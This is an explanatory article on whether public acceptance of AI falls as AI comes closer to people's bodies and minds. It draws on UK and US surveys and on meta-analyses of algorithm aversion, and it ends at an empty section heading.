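# Public acceptance of AI depending on how close it gets to body and mind

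## What closeness to body and mind means, and how acceptance is measured

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the use. Someone who is glad to have AI filter their email may not want it to drive them to work. Researchers in psychology, medicine and technology policy have tried to explain such differences, and one popular explanation is that people accept AI less easily the closer it comes to their bodies and minds.

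People do not always accept AI less as it gets closer to the body. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, found that 86% thought software that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from a scan was beneficial, but only 45% thought the same of driverless cars. The cancer software analyses images of the inside of the body, and its mistakes can kill, while a driverless car touches its passenger only through the seat.

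The other pair is two brain implants, one that might help a paralysed person move again and one that might help a healthy person think faster. The surgery could be much the same. When Pew Research Center (2022), a US polling organisation, asked Americans about computer chips in the brain that speed up thinking, 56% opposed them, according to NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). The question did not cover therapy. *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (Sattler and Pietralla, 2022) found German adults far more favourable to brain devices as treatment than as performance aids.

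The acceptance gradient is the claim that acceptance falls step by step as AI gets closer to body or mind. It could be false in several ways. Acceptance might not vary with closeness at all. It might drop only once, say where a device breaks the skin, and otherwise stay level. Or it might fall as the claim predicts, but only because the systems that come closest also happen to be the most dangerous or the least familiar. The cancer scan and the car already count against the simplest version of the claim, in which closeness alone determines how people rank different uses. They don't count against a more careful version, in which people prefer the less close of two otherwise identical systems.

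### The parts of closeness

Closeness to the body is how far a system touches, enters or physically controls a person's body. Closeness to the mind is how far it reads, changes or stands in for a person's thoughts, feelings, beliefs or relationships. In *Intimate Technology*, an essay for the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, van Est (2014) already broke the idea down, describing technology that settles between people, very close to them and even within them, while coming to know them and taking on human traits. Splitting closeness into six parts helps test how acceptance varies with it, because each part can change while the others stay the same.

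Three kinds of closeness concern the body: contact, entry and control. Contact is ordinary. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) points out that ride restraints, blood-pressure cuffs, airbags and massage chairs all touch people. Few people give them a thought. Entry varies in degree. Electrodes on a headband stimulate the brain through the skull, while deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other conditions, uses electrodes inside the brain. A driverless car controls where its passenger's body goes and how fast, without entering the body. Much also depends on who can turn a device on and off, even though a switch doesn't change how deep an implant sits. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reports from the Pew survey that six in ten Americans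 would consider a brain chip if they could turn it on and off.

The other three parts concern the mind: access to thoughts, influence on thoughts, and replacing a human in a relationship. A brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine or sends signals back, gets access to thoughts directly from the brain. A chatbot gets it when users type what they are feeling. Electrodes and conversation can both influence thoughts, and acceptance may depend on which part of the mind they affect. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, found young, healthy people much more reluctant to take drugs that would improve traits central to who they are, such as social comfort, than drugs for traits like concentration.

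A system replaces a human in a relationship when it takes the place of a nurse, a therapist, a friend or a partner. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people tend to favour AI over a human only where they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Personal treatment is the main purpose of most close relationships.

The table below places eight systems on the six parts. The entries are rough judgements about a typical version of each system, and some are debatable. The blood-pressure cuff is included as an everyday machine for comparison.

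| System | Contact | Entry | Control of the body | Access to thoughts | Influence on thoughts | Replaces a human in a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads cancer scans | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Blood-pressure cuff | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Driverless car | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robotic care assistant | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
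| Brain-stimulating headband | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drug-releasing implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Implanted brain-computer interface | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mental health chatbot | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

These scores don't produce a single ranking. The implanted brain-computer interface equals or exceeds the cuff in every column, so it is closer however the columns are weighted. But the driverless car scores only on the body and the chatbot only on the mind, so which of them is closer depends on how much weight each part gets, and there is no obvious way to set the weights. It is therefore better to test the gradient one part at a time.

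### Three measures of acceptance

The word "acceptance" also covers several things, and many researchers run them together, as the review *Technology acceptability, acceptance and adoption* notes.

An acceptability rating measures how acceptable a respondent thinks a use is for anyone, whether or not they would use it themselves. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate briefly described AI uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Many polls instead ask whether a use is beneficial, good for society or worrying, and the answers to these questions are not interchangeable. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about benefit and concern separately, 91% of respondents thought police facial recognition was beneficial and 39% had concerns about it, so at least three in ten must have held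 both views.

Willingness to use is whether survey respondents say they would use a system themselves. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) described hypothetical implants and gene edits to 5,556 Americans and asked, "If you could obtain this technology today, would you adopt it?" Observed use is what people buy, switch on, go back to, or pick when an experimenter offers them two options.

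Acceptability and willingness can differ because acceptability concerns everybody and willingness concerns only oneself. In Immordino and colleagues' study, most people who said they would never adopt the technology did not want to forbid it to others, and most of those who would adopt it still wanted strict regulation. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral view of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it legal, but not whether they would take it. Sattler and Pietralla, however, found a correlation above 0.8 between acceptability and willingness (1 would be a perfect match). Part of that correlation probably comes from the study design, because some respondents read about treatment and others about enhancement, which pushes both answers up or down together.

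People who say they are willing to use a technology are also predicting their own behaviour, and people are not very good at that. Few AI products that enter the body are on sale, so there is little evidence on how well willingness predicts their use, and the best figures come from health. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, cites research finding that about 47% of people who intend to take an action fail to. People also don't always know what drives their choices. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email,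 but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with.

How much people use AI is an imperfect measure of whether they accept it. Researchers often have to ask people about their use, and people don't always answer accurately. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* reports a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, while students put the figure for their peers at 90%, though both numbers should describe the same population. Use also doesn't always mean consent. Customer service without any human was among the five uses that Eriksson and colleagues' respondents had the most experience with, and customers seldom get to choose it.

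Comparing results from different studies requires a common measure, because a two-point difference is a larger share of a five-point scale than of a seven-point scale. The usual measure is an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). Suppose one group gives a home robot that folds laundry an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, another group gives a robot that helps its owner dress an average of 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The effect size is then 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2.

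Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. At 0.2 the two groups overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the laundry group will give a higher rating than a random person from the other group only about 56 times in 100. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found an average of −0.21, a small lean against it.

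### What else changes along with closeness

Danger is the most obvious factor that gets mixed up with closeness. In *A Survey of Preferences for Sensing Technologies*, a survey of 83 patients in an acute psychiatric unit, 65% would wear a visible monitoring device, 70% would wear one under their clothes, and 20.5% would accept an implanted one. All three devices sense things about the patient, but an implant also requires an operation, with its risks, and the patient can't take it off at bedtime. The drop from 70% to 20.5% therefore reflects danger and loss of control as well as closeness, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

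The purpose of contact also varies, and it can affect acceptance even when the contact is the same. Chen and colleagues had a robot nurse wipe the forearms of 56 people with the same motion every time. Participants who believed the robot meant to clean the arm responded more favourably than those who believed it meant to comfort them. However, comforting could also be seen as a step closer to the mind, since it is something a person does for another person.

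The measured effect of purpose depends on what else the researchers change. In Sattler and Pietralla's German study, ratings fell by about two points on a scale from 0 to 4 when the use changed from medical to performance enhancement. Immordino and colleagues kept the technology the same and changed only whether it restored people to typical levels or took them above those levels, and the share who would adopt it fell by about five percentage points, from roughly half. In the German study, the enhancement version also left out the illness, which may explain most of the difference.

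Acceptance also depends on how far the system acts alone. People prefer AI as an adviser with limited powers, and they want a human involved even without evidence that this improves results, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an overview of earlier research. This may explain much of the gap in acceptance between AI that reads cancer scans, which can leave the decision to a doctor, and driverless cars, which must decide on their own.

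The effect of familiarity is harder to determine. Eriksson and colleagues found that people gave the highest acceptability ratings to the uses they had most experience with. The study surveyed people only once, so experience may increase acceptance, or people may try what they already accept. Having heard of a use does not seem to be enough for people to accept it, since 93% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had heard of driverless cars.

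Finally, acceptance may depend on who benefits. A cancer scan plainly benefits the patient, but about 45% of Immordino and colleagues' respondents expected enhancement technologies mainly to benefit the wealthy. A person might oppose an implant for that reason without minding where in the body it goes.

### What would show that closeness itself matters

A direct test would keep the use, danger and purpose the same and vary only the closeness. Two randomly assigned groups would read about the same device for the same illness with the same odds of harm, but one group would read that it sits on a headband and the other that it sits inside the skull. Asking people to rank existing methods can't isolate the effect of closeness. In *Neuromodulation perception by the general public*, Atkinson-Clement, Junor and Kaiser (2025) had 784 people rank drugs, brain implants, ultrasound, and magnetic and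 electrical stimulation, which differ in risk and familiarity as well as in how far they go into the body.

Sattler and Pietralla came close to a direct test by randomly assigning purpose and invasiveness (worn or implanted). Implants scored 0.2 to 0.35 points lower than worn devices on the five-point scale. The difference is real but fragile, since asking the moral question first shifted willingness by about 0.2 points. They also suggest that respondents may have been reacting to the higher risk of an implant. Immordino and colleagues set the odds of side effects at 1 in 100 in every description, but they compared implants with gene edits and included no worn device. A study combining the two designs would be a better test than either.

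Even then, respondents might not believe the stated odds. In a choice exercise for the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the application generally influenced people's choices more than the risks or benefits attached to it. A careful study would ask respondents how dangerous they think each version is and check that the answers match.

Even better surveys can't remove the link between closeness and danger, because putting an electrode deep in the brain requires surgery. If people object to implants only because of the surgery, the gradient will still predict how they react to real products, and safer surgery should win them over. But if they still prefer the headband when they believe the risks are equal, safer surgery will not be enough.

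## Many uses of AI rated side by side

Some surveys ask people to rate many uses of AI at once. They show whether the closest uses rank lowest, as the acceptance gradient predicts, and what the low-rated uses have in common, but they can't isolate the effect of closeness. The two most useful are an American survey of a hundred uses and a British survey of eight.

### A hundred uses in the United States

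Eriksson and colleagues recruited 589 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the national population on sex, age and political affiliation. Half of the hundred uses were personal, such as letting AI order the groceries, and half were organisational, such as letting AI make hiring decisions. Twenty were about how people treat AI, such as whether they thank it, and have little to do with how close AI gets to body and mind.

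Each participant rated 12 randomly assigned uses, so each use had about 70 raters. For each use, participants first reported their experience with it, then ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. If the ratings of a typical use have a standard deviation of about 1.5, an average from 70 people could easily be off by a third of a point, so small differences between uses mean little.

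The table below shows sixteen of the uses, grouped by closeness. The closeness labels are rough judgements based on the six parts described earlier. The last three columns give the share of raters who ticked each quality.

| Use | Closeness | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manages childbirth | Body: contact | 1.75 | 89% | 14% | 75% |
| Robot cares for children | Body: contact; replaces a human | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% |
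| Robot performs surgery, no doctor present | Body: entry | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% |
| AI flies passenger planes, no pilot onboard | Body: control | 1.94 | 93% | 24% | 58% |
| Merging with AI to enhance cognition | Body: entry; mind: influence | 2.70 | 57% | 28% | 64% |
| Robot cares for an elderly parent | Body: contact; replaces a human | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| Merging with AI to regain physical abilities | Body: entry | 4.36 | 38% | 63% | 44% |
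| Romantic relationship with a robot | Mind: replaces a human | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 97% |
| AI psychologist as main mental health support | Mind: influence; replaces a human | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 42% |
| AI gives emotional support in personal crises | Mind: influence; replaces a human | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 58% |
| AI analyses personality and suggests improvements | Mind: access and influence | 4.99 | 33% | 64% | 36% |
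| Daily assistant for people with cognitive disabilities | Mind: influence | 5.62 | 36% | 83% | 11% |
| AI decides on launching nuclear bombs | None | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 62% |
| AI sets criminal sentences, no human review | None | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% |
| AI detects financial fraud | None | 5.60 | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| AI helps with daily office tasks | None | 5.88 | 15% | 76% | 8% |

The lowest-rated uses partly support the idea that people accept AI less the closer it gets to body and mind. Robots that deliver babies, look after children or operate without a doctor all score below 2. But participants found it even less acceptable to let AI decide on launching nuclear bombs, and they rated criminal sentencing by AI about the same as robot childcare. Bombs and prison sentences could be counted as close to the body because they affect it more drastically than any care robot does, but closeness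 would then mean the same as harm, and the idea would only be that people dislike harmful uses.

Ratings for uses close to the mind span most of the scale. People rate emotional support during a crisis slightly above neutral, and they rate an assistant for people with cognitive disabilities nearly as highly as help with office work.

Eriksson and colleagues sorted their uses into groups of ten, and averaging the ratings in each group gives a similar result. The uses in personal care and wellbeing, nearly all close to body or mind, average 3.76. Workplace uses average 4.45, as the gradient predicts. But uses in government and law average only 2.97, even though hardly any come close to anyone's body or mind. These averages depend heavily on which uses the researchers included, so they don't measure how people feel about a whole field.

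The wording of the items also matters. Many of the lowest-rated uses include a phrase that removes human control, such as "without human review" or "without a human doctor present". The 1.90 for robot surgery therefore applies to unsupervised surgery, not to a robot that a surgeon operates. Wording probably also explains much of the gap between the AI psychologist (3.14) and emotional support (4.25). The two uses are similarly personal, but the psychologist item makes AI the person's "main source" of help, and 81% of raters called it risky, compared with 37% for emotional support.

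Two of the items differ almost only in physical closeness. A romantic relationship with an AI robot scored 1.89, and one with an AI that has no body and communicates by voice or text scored 2.11. The 0.22 gap could be due to chance. Giving the AI a body may make little difference to people who already object to the relationship, or the ratings may be so close to the minimum that they have little room to fall.

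### How well five qualities predict the ratings

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether they could predict a use's average rating from the share of raters who ticked each of five qualities. They fitted a formula to 99 of the 100 uses, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses. With risk and benefit alone, the figure was 69.6%, so those two qualities explain most of the variation and the other three explain most of the rest.

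The formula predicts average ratings much better than it could predict any one person's ratings. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses. The rest came from differences between people and from chance.

The 91.4% is also open to doubt because the same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings a few minutes apart, and someone who dislikes a use may tick everything bad about it. Suppose that opponents of any use tick "risky" 80% of the time and supporters 20% of the time, however dangerous the use really is. If 90% of people oppose a use, 74% of all raters will call it risky. If 10% oppose it, only 26% will. Risk would then seem to explain acceptability, even though the "risky" ticks only reflected how many people opposed each use.

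To deal with this, the researchers calculated each quality separately among people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two figures with equal weight. In the example above, both uses would now score 50% for risk, and the false pattern would disappear. Predictions based on these figures accounted for 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before and slightly below the 50% threshold the researchers had set in advance for their main test.

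The strict check probably overcorrects. If a use is dangerous, many people will oppose it for that reason, and giving its few supporters half the weight hides this. Nuclear launch has an average rating of 1.31 from about 70 people, so at most about five can have found it acceptable, and those few account for half of its risk score. The real predictive power of the five qualities probably lies between the two figures.

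Closeness isn't one of the five qualities. If they really explain 91.4% of the variation, closeness can add very little beyond them, and it would have to work mainly by changing how risky, useful or unnatural a use seems. Unnaturalness is the most likely of these, since the eight uses that raters most often called unnatural all concern bodies or personal relationships. They include romantic and sexual relationships with AI, an AI copy of a person that talks to others after that person's death, a pet merged with AI, and robots that care for children.

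But people accept some uses that they find unnatural. Emotional support from AI and passenger planes without pilots each struck 58% of raters as "unnatural", yet emotional support scored 4.25 and the planes 1.94. The difference is that most raters saw a benefit in emotional support and almost all saw a risk in the planes.

In a smaller American study, *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build various text-based AI systems, none of which touch the body. Five were personal health tools, ranging from one that suggests healthier alternatives to favourite foods to one that gives a medical assessment before a consultation. Acceptance fell as the risk level rose. The riskier tools also do more of what a doctor does, however, so closeness to the mind may have risen along with the risk.

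Mun and colleagues also sorted people's reasons into weighing costs against benefits and appealing to rules. People who rejected a system appealed to rules more often. One such rule was that some work needs a human being, an objection that would remain even if the system were made safer.

### A worked example: merging with AI

Two of the hundred uses involve physically merging with AI. Merging to regain "physical abilities lost due to injury or illness" scored 4.36, while merging to enhance one's cognitive abilities scored 2.70. The gap suggests that closeness to the body is not all that matters.

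Eriksson and colleagues' formula for personal uses shows where the gap comes from. In the formula, each quality is the share of raters who ticked it, from 0 to 1:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

A use would score 3.90, almost exactly neutral, if nobody ticked anything, and 6.62 if everybody ticked only "benefit". The next table applies the formula to the two kinds of merging. The last column gives the difference in shares times the weight, which is the part of the gap that each quality accounts for.

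| Quality | Regaining physical abilities | Enhancing cognition | Weight | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.38 | 0.57 | −1.04 | 0.20 |
| Benefit | 0.63 | 0.28 | +2.72 | 0.95 |
| Dishonesty | 0.05 | 0.17 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.44 | 0.64 | −1.59 | 0.32 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Predicted rating** | 4.45 | 2.83 | | 1.62 |
| **Actual rating** | 4.36 | 2.70 | | 1.66 |

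The predictions are close to the real ratings. Benefit accounts for 0.95 of the 1.62-point gap between merging for recovery and merging for enhancement, and risk for only 0.20. People thought merging was riskier for enhancement, but neither item describes the procedure, so the purpose may have affected how risky it seemed.

One item is about restoring a physical ability and the other is about enhancing a mental one, so the gap could reflect a preference for therapy over enhancement, a reluctance to let AI into one's thinking, or both. Asking people about merging with AI to recover lost memory, and about merging with AI to become stronger than normal, would help to separate these explanations. In Immordino and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, changing the purpose alone reduced willingness to adopt by only about five percentage points, which hints that purpose may not explain the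 whole gap.

The large role of benefit also needs some caution. Supporters and opponents of a use agreed fairly well on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all on which were beneficial (0.20). Only 28% of raters thought that enhancing someone's cognition would benefit anyone, which is odd because the person enhanced would presumably gain. Some raters may have left the benefit box empty simply because they disapproved of the use.

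### Experience with a use

People who had used AI more tended to rate its uses as more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22. For personal uses, acceptance was more closely related to experience with the particular use, with a typical correlation of 0.34. For organisational uses, the typical correlation was 0.21, even though people often don't choose those uses. So the link can't come entirely from people trying what they already like, although it could still come from a generally positive attitude to AI.

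Experience and acceptance are linked much more strongly across uses than across people, with a correlation of about 0.7 between a use's average experience and its average acceptability. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which people try the acceptable uses first and then accept them even more. If they are right, uses with low initial ratings will have trouble spreading, since few people will gain the experience that might change their minds. The researchers also estimated that the five qualities accounted for about 44% of the effect of experience on acceptance. People with experience of a use tended to see more benefit in it, and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness.

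Almost nobody has experience of the uses closest to the body, which complicates the test of the gradient. On a scale from 1 to 5, average experience was between 1.05 and 1.42 for robot partners, robot childcare, robot surgery, robot childbirth and both kinds of merging. Unfamiliarity might explain part of their low ratings, but not the gap between the two kinds of merging. Participants found merging to regain physical abilities far more acceptable than merging to enhance cognition, even though they reported slightly less experience with it (1.29 versus 1.42).

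### Eight uses in Britain

The British survey covers fewer uses but has a better sample. The Ada Lovelace Institute ran it with the Alan Turing Institute. The 3,513 respondents belonged to a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited by random selection, and 62% of those invited took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The institutes included extra people with low incomes, with few digital skills, and from Black and Asian backgrounds, and weighted the answers to match the population. Every respondent answered questions about all eight uses.

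The researchers scored each respondent's answers on benefit and concern from 0 to 3, then subtracted concern from benefit to get a net benefit between −3 and +3. Someone who finds a use fairly beneficial (2) but is very concerned about it (3) scores −1.

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, compared the same answers between the most left-wing third of respondents and the most right-wing third. In the table below, the overall scores marked "about" are midpoints between those two groups. They should be good estimates, because the midpoint is within 0.03 of the overall score for the other five uses.

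| Use | Closeness | Net benefit | Left-wing third | Right-wing third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | None | 1.34 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | None | 1.17 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | Mind: slight | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | None | about 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | Body: contact; partly replaces a human | −0.07 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
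| Assessing eligibility for welfare | None | about −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | Mind: influence; partly replaces a human | −0.56 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Driverless cars | Body: control | about −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

This ranking fits the gradient better than the American one does. The four uses with positive scores are at most slightly close to body or mind, and three of the four with negative scores are clearly close to one or the other. The fourth, welfare, is the only clear exception.

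But the fit depends on which eight uses the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute chose for their 2024 survey, which dropped most of the uses that had broken the pattern in their first. The first survey, in November 2022, asked about 17 uses, and concern outweighed benefit for five of them: autonomous weapons, driverless cars, software that screens job applications, and targeted adverts for products and for political parties. Job screening is among the five although it has nothing to do with the body and little to do with the mind. Benefit outweighed concern for robotic care assistants, which the survey described as helping patients to wash and dress.

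The order of some uses also differs between the two countries. Four British uses have rough counterparts among the hundred American ones: robot care, welfare eligibility, AI for mental health and driverless cars. Britons rated robot care highest of the four and driverless cars lowest. Americans rated welfare eligibility highest (3.59), followed by driverless cars (3.43), the AI psychologist (3.14) and a robot caring for an elderly parent (2.82). The 2022 British description of robot care included a human care assistant on call, while the American item described "relying on" a robot for both company and personal hygiene. The American car had no human in it, so it posed no danger to a passenger. Small differences in description like these seem enough to reverse the order, so it is risky to read much into any single ranking.

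Respondents' main worries differed by use. For driverless cars, the most common was unreliability (69%). For robotic care assistants and mental health chatbots, it was the loss of human interaction (82% and 68%), while 59% worried that care assistants would be unsafe. Cars and care robots both come close to the body, but people mostly fear that the car will fail and that the robot will replace a human. Better engineering could make cars more reliable, but even a care robot that worked perfectly would leave patients with less human company.

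Acceptance also depends on whom a use might hurt. Facial recognition got the second-highest score of the eight uses, but 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about it, compared with 39% of the public. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need welfare and be refused a loan, gave most of the uses lower net benefit scores, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and other differences.

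Politics matters most for the uses furthest from body and mind. The gap between the left-wing and right-wing thirds of respondents was 0.8 points for welfare eligibility, 0.7 for facial recognition and 0.5 for loans. It was 0.3 for mental health chatbots, 0.1 for robotic care and zero for driverless cars. Sippy and colleagues also found that libertarian respondents were more positive than authoritarian ones about driverless cars and care robots, and less positive about facial recognition and welfare decisions.

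Despite the low score for welfare, people in the UK government's tracker survey were especially positive about using AI to identify people who need financial support, and about using it to detect cancer. A system that finds people who need money may use much the same data as one that decides whether they get it, but its purpose is to help people rather than to turn some of them away.

Between the two British surveys, perceived benefits stayed roughly the same while concern grew. The net benefit score fell from 1.58 to 1.34 for cancer scans, from 1.23 to 1.17 for facial recognition, and from positive to slightly negative for robotic care assistants. Concern rose most about welfare eligibility, from 44% of respondents to 59%, so the growing worry isn't specific to uses close to the body or mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that concern rose for all six uses in both surveys, while NatCen's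 *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that it rose for all of them except driverless cars. Over the same period, the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%.

The comparison over time is only approximate. The first survey covered Great Britain, and each person answered questions about nine of the 17 uses. The second added Northern Ireland and used a different panel, and everyone answered questions about every use. The institutes treat the changes as a sign of a trend, not proof. A later British survey, *UK Compass*, is consistent with that trend, with 69% of adults concerned about the future of AI and 19% excited. Respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in only five of 18 areas of life, including healthcare.

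## Experiments that compare a human with a machine

Surveys that rate many uses of AI mix people's reactions to the machine with their reactions to the task. Someone who gives a low rating to a robot delivering a baby may object to the robot, or may find childbirth frightening whoever is in charge. Experiments can separate the two reactions by keeping the task the same and changing only who does it. For example, half the participants read about medical advice from a doctor, and half read about the same advice from a computer. If people trust the computer's version less, the task can't be the reason.

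Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human to a machine that does the task as well or better, and algorithm appreciation when people give more weight to a machine's judgement than to a human's. If the acceptance gradient holds, aversion should grow as the task moves closer to a person's body or mind.

### How the field began

Psychologists were comparing trust in humans and machines by 2000, but *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term in its title. Its forecasting tasks included predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the results, some made their own forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on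 it, even if they had just seen it beat the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants guessed a number, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise the guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their guesses further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

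Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, compared trust in algorithms and in people across many tasks. Participants trusted algorithms least, relative to people, on tasks that seemed to call for feeling or intuition. They were warier of an algorithm's dating advice than of its financial advice. When the researchers described a task as more measurable, trust in the algorithm rose. This comes close to a gradient for the mind, but one based on how much feeling a task seems to require rather than on how close the AI gets.

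By 2025 there were hundreds of such experiments, and four teams combined them in meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many studies. In all four, a positive effect size means that people favoured AI, and a negative one that they favoured the human. The teams probably drew on many of the same experiments, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Capability and personal treatment

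Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They tested the rule mentioned earlier, that people favour AI if it seems more capable than a human at the task and personal treatment seems unnecessary, and otherwise favour the human.

The average effect size was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. This means that if one group rates an AI and another rates a human doing the same job, a random person from the AI group will give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time when both conditions hold, and about 36% of the time otherwise.

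The researchers sorted the studies by having coders rate each situation for AI's capability and the need for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. AI seemed capable of predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, and neither task seemed to need much personal treatment. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films did seem to need it, although AI does both at least as well as people do. Running an experiment on human volunteers needed little personal treatment, but AI did not seem capable enough.

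The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results into four groups and repeats the analysis in three ways. The first divides high ratings from low ones at the median, the second leaves out eight extreme results, and the third leaves out the weaker half of the studies. The researchers judged a study's quality by four signs, including whether it checked that participants were paying attention and whether its plans were registered in advance. The table gives the average effect size for each group.

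| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems needed | Split at the median | Without extreme results | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| No | Yes | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| No | No | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

In every analysis, the effect is positive only in the top row, so the rule holds up well. The other rows show no steady trend. Where AI seems more capable, a need for personal treatment lowers the effect size by 0.56 to 0.70. Where AI seems less capable, people are no more averse to it in personal tasks than in impersonal ones, and if anything less averse.

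In the table, AI that seems capable scores 0.74 to 0.90 higher than AI that doesn't in impersonal tasks, but almost the same in personal tasks. If this pattern held as AI improved, people would accept it more for sales forecasts but not for diagnoses, where patients often feel that a machine overlooks what is unique about them. This is very uncertain, because the table compares different tasks, not one task before and after AI got better at it. There are also few results for capable AI in personal tasks, between 24 and 56 depending on the analysis.

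The coders' ratings are the weakest part of the method, since the coders were not the people in the experiments. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees the screening of applications as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal, and a single rating can't capture both views. The reasoning could also be circular, because a coder who knows that people distrust AI for some task may rate AI as less capable at it, and capability will then seem to explain the distrust.

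Even with good ratings, the rule predicts averages much better than single studies. In the favourable group, the researchers expect 80% of new studies to have effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so quite a few would still show aversion.

### Fields where aversion is strongest

Zehnle and colleagues, whose average of −0.21 appears earlier, studied consumers in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025). The paper draws on 172 studies published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants. The table below shows the average effect size in seven fields, and the researchers posted the detailed figures online as *Descriptive Statistics*. The closeness labels are rough judgements about the typical use in each field.

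| Field | Closeness | Number of results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Body: control | 7 | −0.80 |
| Law and public safety | None | 28 | −0.45 |
| Social welfare | None | 15 | −0.40 |
| Investing and finance | None | 60 | −0.26 |
| Healthcare | Body or mind: varies | 55 | −0.19 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | None or slight | 81 | −0.18 |
| Operations and management | None | 167 | −0.12 |

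Transport fits the gradient, but its average comes from only seven results and could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −1.5. Law and welfare are the only fields that differ reliably from business operations, and neither comes close to anyone's body or mind. Healthcare, which often does, is in the lower half of the table. Government and law also rank near the bottom in the American ratings of a hundred uses, so this is probably not a quirk of the experiments.

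The AI's role seems to matter more than the field. The average was −0.28 where AI acted largely on its own. Where its role was limited, the average was −0.05, too small to tell apart from zero. The average also depended on what participants learned about the AI's performance. It was −0.53 when they learned that the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when the two were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better.

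People were averse to AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) but indifferent when it was an ordinary person (0.01). This may explain part of the apparent gradient in acceptance, because the alternative to AI in surgery or psychotherapy is nearly always a highly trained professional. Reluctance to use AI there could partly be respect for surgeons and therapists.

### AI as a tool and as an agent

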